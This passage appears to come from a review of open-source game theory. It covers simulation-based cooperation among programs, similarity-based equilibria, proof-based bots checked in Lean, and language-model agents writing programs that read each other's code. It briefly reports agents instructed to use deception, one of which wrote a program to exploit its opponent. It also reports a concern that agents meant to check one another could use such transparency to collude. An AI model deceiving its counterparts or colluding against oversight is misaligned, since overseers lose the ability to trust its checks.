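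Two pirates can limit the third to a payoff of 9 by both hiring lawyers, so the minimax payoff is at most 9. Cooperation yields 10, so the folk theorem applies. With shared randomness, each program can cooperate if every earlier action was "cooperate" and hire a lawyer otherwise.

Suppose a pirate's program first defects at a certain time step. If the actual game is on that step, which has probability ε given that the game gets that far, the pirate gets at most 14, a gain of at most 4. If the actual game is on a later step, the other two programs find the defection in their simulations and hire lawyers, so the pirate gets at most 9, a loss of at least 1. Defection therefore doesn't increase the pirate's average payoff if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, or ε ≤ 1/5. With ε = 0.05, a pirate who defects loses at least 0.75 on average.

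### Without shared randomness

If the players have no shared list, each program can use its own private list and run the others on shortened copies of it. These programs, called uncorrelated ε-grounded πBots, halt for the same reason as before. But two programs now simulate different histories, and neither has to match what happens in the actual game. One program may simulate a defection and hire a lawyer while the other simulates none and cooperates, and a single lawyer has no effect on a defector.

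Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that looks at the number just after the first one below ε and defects if that number is below 3/4. Every shortened copy of a list still contains this number, so in any one program's simulations pirate 1 either defects at every time step or cooperates at every time step. Pirates 2 and 3 therefore each miss the defection with probability at least 1/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 does in the actual game.

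Suppose that they detect it as often as possible, with probability 3/4 each, and respond in one of two ways:

- **Both hire lawyers.** With probability 9/16 both detect the defection and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, which averages 13. The overall average is 10.75.
- **Both defect.** Pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4 and gets 14, being first in order. With probability 1/4 pirate 1 cooperates, and then gets 10 only if both others missed the defection and cooperate too. The overall average is about 10.66.

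Mixing the two punishments does not help, because Pirate 1 earns more than 10 under either one. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium of these programs.

A more sophisticated simulation can't fix this. Cooper and colleagues define a simulationist program as one that uses the other players' programs only by running them, and runs them only on the players' own programs or on other simulationist programs. Without the second condition, a program could run its opponent on a program that inspects the opponent's text, and the response could reveal details of the opponent's code.

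They prove that no simulationist programs sustain cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness, as long as the programs' halting doesn't depend on what the simulated programs output. (Otherwise, a program could punish a defector by running forever.) A program's time step is now the depth of its deepest chain of nested calls. If a player deviates only from step t onwards, another program can detect this only when its own time step is at least t + 1. The proof then goes as follows:

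1. Let t be the latest step such that pirate 1 is on step t or later with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from step t onwards.
2. Punishing by defecting fails, because pirate 1 would still average at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. The others must hire lawyers.
3. For this to deter pirate 1, pirate 2 must detect the defection with probability at least 3/4, even if pirate 3 always detects it. So pirate 2 must be on step t + 1 or later with probability at least 3/4.
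4. Now suppose that pirate 2 defects from step t + 1 onwards. By the same argument, pirate 1 must be on step t + 2 or later with probability at least 3/4.
5. This contradicts the choice of t as the latest such step.

By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, programs that compare source code can sustain cooperation here. So although simulation is more robust than comparing source code, without shared randomness it cannot sustain some of the equilibria that comparison can.

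The difficulty disappears when payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Expected payoffs then depend only on how likely each punishment is, not on whether punishments coincide. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games that doesn't require shared randomness. These games include the Prisoner's Dilemma and the game in which player 1 moves 3 between the other two. In the second game, player 1's program can now look through the simulated history and punish whoever defected first, and cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

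### Which equilibria are still unknown

Even in two-player games, the new programs reach equilibria that the 2019 version can't. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, and sending it doubles it to $6. Player 2 then returns either $4 or $2. Suppose the players want player 1 to always send the money and player 2 to return each amount about half the time. The 2019 program receives a single action, so it can't determine whether a $2 return is one of the permitted ones. The new programs can follow a schedule in which player 2 returns $4 in odd rounds and $2 in even ones, and player 1 keeps the money after a $2 return in an odd round.

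More general simulationist programs can do better still. Suppose player 2 can now return only $4 or nothing. If player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the result is "return $4", player 2 can keep everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25 instead of $2. The uncorrelated ε-grounded πBot has the same weakness despite its longer history, because player 2 can make the simulated actions identical in every round. But if player 2's program returns $4 without simulating anyone, player 1 can run it twice on independent random numbers and send the money only if both results are "return $4". Player 2 then no longer gains by sometimes keeping everything.

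Nobody has determined exactly which payoffs simulationist programs can reach without shared randomness. For two players, the known limits don't rule out outcomes that give each player more than their minimax payoff and are efficient, meaning roughly that any change, however small, would hurt someone. It is not known whether programs exist that reach all of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues sketch a candidate that samples each earlier time step several times and lets players have different probabilities of being on each step, but they only conjecture what it can achieve.

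### How much the players must agree on

Unlike the ε-grounded FairBot, the newer programs require the players to agree on a common source of random numbers. Filan objected that the world has many public sources of randomness, and many ways to turn each of them into a test of whether a number is below ε. Oesterheld accepted that this is a drawback of the newer scheme.

If the players choose different values of ε, their programs still halt, at the latest when the simulations reach a random number below all of these values. But the programs no longer correspond to players in one repeated game, so the folk theorem doesn't cover them. If the players use different random sources, they are back in the setting without shared randomness.

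The players may also need to agree on when to punish private randomness, and Filan doubted that they would. A player might reasonably think that their use of random numbers is their own business, for example when choosing a password. Oesterheld replied that private randomness is harmless in some games and needs no punishment there, but that it does harm in others. For example, a thief might pick one of 20 targets at random when the other players can stop the theft only by guarding the right target.

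Players without a trusted public source of randomness could create one themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random string of bits in their program. The programs would combine these strings into one that is uniformly random if even one player chose theirs at random, and then generate the shared list from it. To do this, the programs would have to find the strings in each other's code, which requires some agreement about format. Because the strings are finite, there would also be a last possible time step. A program that could detect it was on that step could safely defect, since no later program could be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues expect long strings to make this hard to exploit, but leave the details to future work.

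## Cooperation when agents see only part of each other

All the programs described so far need the opponent's complete source code, whether they compare it, prove things about it or run it. Oesterheld told Filan that he expects players will rarely see this much, partly because they have secrets to keep. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies a setting in which each player's policy receives only a single number measuring how different the two policies are.

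Full transparency is rare, and it has two drawbacks even where it exists. First, it allows too many equilibria. Under the folk theorems, players can get stuck in equilibria with payoffs barely above their minimax payoffs, which in some games are far worse than what they would get without readable code. Second, it makes learning hard. If two neural networks read each other, at least one must take in a network as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are orders of magnitude larger than their inputs.

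Oesterheld and colleagues knew of only one published learning experiment, by Adrian Hutter in 2020. Hutter avoided this problem by fixing the programs' structure to the one in Oesterheld's 2019 paper and leaving only a few parameters to learn. Players still failed to cooperate when each learned the best response to the other. Players cooperated only when they used learning methods that account for how one player's choices affect what the other learns.

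### Cooperating with similar policies

In a diff meta game, each of two players submits a policy for an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A policy is a rule that turns a number into an action, possibly a random one. A function called diff compares the two policies and gives each policy a number, possibly with noise. A low number indicates that the policies are similar. A trusted mediator could supply the numbers, or agents might estimate them, for example from the fact that both policies came from the same code base.

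In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each player chooses only a threshold, θ₁ or θ₂. Each player's policy receives a number, which is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus noise, and cooperates if that number is at most its threshold. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, they differ by 1/4, so player 1's policy cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4. Player 2's policy cooperates with probability 1/2.

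If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose player 1 lowers their threshold by a small amount δ. This makes player 1's policy less cooperative in two ways, since its number rises by δ and its threshold falls by δ. It now defects with probability 2δ, which gains player 1 2δ. Player 2's number also rises by δ but player 2's threshold stays at 1, so player 2's policy defects with probability δ. This costs player 1 3δ, for a net loss of δ. Larger changes don't help either:

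| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. Two policies that share any other threshold between 0 and 1 are also in equilibrium, and each cooperates with a probability equal to that threshold. If both thresholds are 0 or less, the policies are in equilibrium even if their thresholds differ, and both always defect.

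More noise doesn't necessarily make cooperation harder. If the noise ranged from 0 to 10, the players could multiply their thresholds by ten and get the same outcomes. But if the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, these threshold policies have no equilibrium in which both players always cooperate. If the noise is normal and cooperating gives the other player 2 instead of 3, the policies cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

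### Which outcomes are possible

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for diff meta games. A pair of strategies can be the outcome of an equilibrium under some diff function if and only if it gives each player at least their minimax payoff. This holds even if the diff function can only return 0 or 1. In the equilibrium, each player submits a policy that plays its strategy from the pair if it receives 0 and holds the opponent to their minimax payoff if it receives 1. The diff function returns 0 if the players submit exactly these two policies, and 1 otherwise. CliqueBot works similarly, except that it compares the programs itself.

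The theorem allows any diff function, so the number need not measure similarity in the ordinary sense. For example, in an equilibrium one player can always cooperate while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time. The construction assigns 0 to these two different policies but 1 to a policy facing its own copy.

A uniqueness theorem excludes such lopsided outcomes from the best equilibria. It applies to threshold policies, which may now play any strategy below the threshold and any other above it, under four conditions:

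- The game is symmetric and its payoffs are additively separable, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- The diff function treats the two players alike.
- A policy is at least as likely to receive a low number when it faces its own copy as when it faces any other policy.
- Whatever strategy a player wants to play, some policy plays it, at least approximately, while triggering the opponent's above-threshold response as often as any policy can.

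Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, meaning that no other is at least as good for both players and better for one. Roughly, if one player got less, that player could submit a copy of the other's policy. Copies tend to receive low numbers, and policies in equilibrium treat an opponent better when they receive a low number, so the copy would raise that player's payoff.

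The theorem only partly solves the problem of too many equilibria. In the threshold example, it singles out mutual cooperation as the best equilibrium, but mutual defection and the lower shared thresholds are still equilibria, so the players could end up in one of those instead.

### Learning to cooperate with copies

To test whether neural networks could learn these equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues designed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated task. Each player's action is a mathematical function, and the payoffs depend on how close the players' functions are to two fixed functions, one for full cooperation and one for full defection. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. Each network received a number equal to the average distance between the two networks' outputs on random inputs, plus noise. The networks took turns training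 to do better against the other's current version.

In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting. The average payoff was −5.26, and in every run at least one player got less than −5. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies is the best response to a copy of itself, but defecting is best against an opponent that doesn't yet respond to similarity. Neither network therefore gains by starting to cooperate, and neither is likely to reach such a complicated policy by chance.

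The researchers then added a pretraining stage in which each network learned to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated networks. In all 28 runs, the pretrained networks cooperated at low numbers and moved towards defection at higher ones. When these networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the uniqueness theorem.

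The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Pretraining teaches a policy to tell copies from random networks, but not to recognise a trained opponent that is fairly similar yet uncooperative. This weakness could matter more in other games. Training only approximates best responses, so the final policies may not be exact equilibria even though training settled down.

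### Uncertain knowledge of the opponent's program

Duclaux and colleagues instead model partial transparency by giving each program a list of programs that the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each. To study this, they first needed to know how the programs would play if they could identify each other exactly.

They worked out these outcomes in Lean, which checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. The team settled 69 of the 78 pairings among 12 programs, including each program against itself. The other nine depend on the unsolved question of how long a proof must be to show that a proof search fails.

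One of the settled pairings answers a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. It matches the bounded version of proof-based FairBot, here called DupocBot, against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Both have the same limit on proof length. The argument uses the symmetry between the two programs:

1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa.
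2. The proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the same exchange turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging the actions in both programs therefore reverses what each of them does.
3. But exchanging the actions in both programs just gives the same match with the players' places swapped. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

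With the payoffs used above, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0.

The team also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues that a certain program cooperates with CooperateBot. The program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and once its search limit is large enough, it defects against every program, including CooperateBot. Finding a proof of this conditional would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the conditional would be true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

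Duclaux and colleagues show that partial information supports new outcomes only if it reveals something about behaviour. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. Then, if players don't choose their programs at random, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game. In the threshold example, by contrast, if both players have the same threshold, neither can become less cooperative without raising the number the opponent's policy receives.

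The experiments included eight programs, among them CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four simulate the opponent against fixed test programs such as CooperateBot. The ε-grounded FairBot was not included. Under partial transparency, each program has a list of possible opponents and cooperates if the ones it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least some threshold, such as 80%. DupocBot is then no longer completely safe, because its actual opponent may be one it would not cooperate with under full transparency.

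The team measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. They made programs hard to tell apart in two ways, by confusing those that behave alike or those with similar code. For each required probability from 50% upwards, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a certain level of transparency and remained one at every higher level:

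| Probability required to cooperate | Transparency needed when similar behaviour causes confusion | Transparency needed when similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population reached full cooperation when transparency was at or above the level in the table. Below that level, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, although some cycled without settling.

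Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but a partially cooperative equilibrium also appeared at higher levels, so more information made better outcomes possible. Duclaux and colleagues worry that agents meant to check one another could use such information to collude.

The results depend on the choice of programs and on the assumption that, in two of the unsettled pairings, the proofs DupocBot would need are too long for it to find. If these proofs are short enough, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency. But when the required probability is high, it is also an equilibrium in some separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no longer a single threshold.

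### Language models as players

Oesterheld suggested to Filan that language models could be used to study partial transparency. A player's program could be a prompt for a known model, and the opponent could read the prompt even if it couldn't make much use of the model's weights. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies a fully transparent version, in which language models write ordinary programs that can read each other's code.

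The researchers first tested whether models could understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84.2% with every name replaced by a meaningless string. The models did worse on strategies that use randomness. Much stronger models have since overtaken them.

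In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches, and the researchers repeated each pairing ten times. Before writing a new program, each agent saw the previous results and its opponent's last program. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. Each match was either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which taking the opponent's coins hurts the opponent.

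The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat. The researchers also modelled what would happen if the more successful types of agent became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive agents, while in the coin game the plain score-maximisers took over.

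These results don't show that readable code produced the cooperation, because players in a repeated game can also cooperate by responding to past moves. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini wrote best responses to an opponent's code in single-round games. But both players received the same payoff, so neither had an incentive to defect.

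Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe only one program that simulates its opponent, and they do not report an ε-grounded FairBot. A deceptive agent wrote the program for the coin game to exploit its opponent rather than cooperate. For each possible move, the program predicts the opponent's reply using a rule taken from the opponent's previous program, without running the current one. It then picks the move that gives it the largest immediate advantage. The instructions encouraged agents to analyse the opponent's code with a parser, which may have steered them away from running it.

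In a separate experiment, the researchers asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The agents worked independently, so their programs were unlikely to match exactly, and CliqueBots written this way would probably have defected throughout. Over ten matches of 20 rounds each, the agents' programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat when the code comparison was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from recognising similar code.
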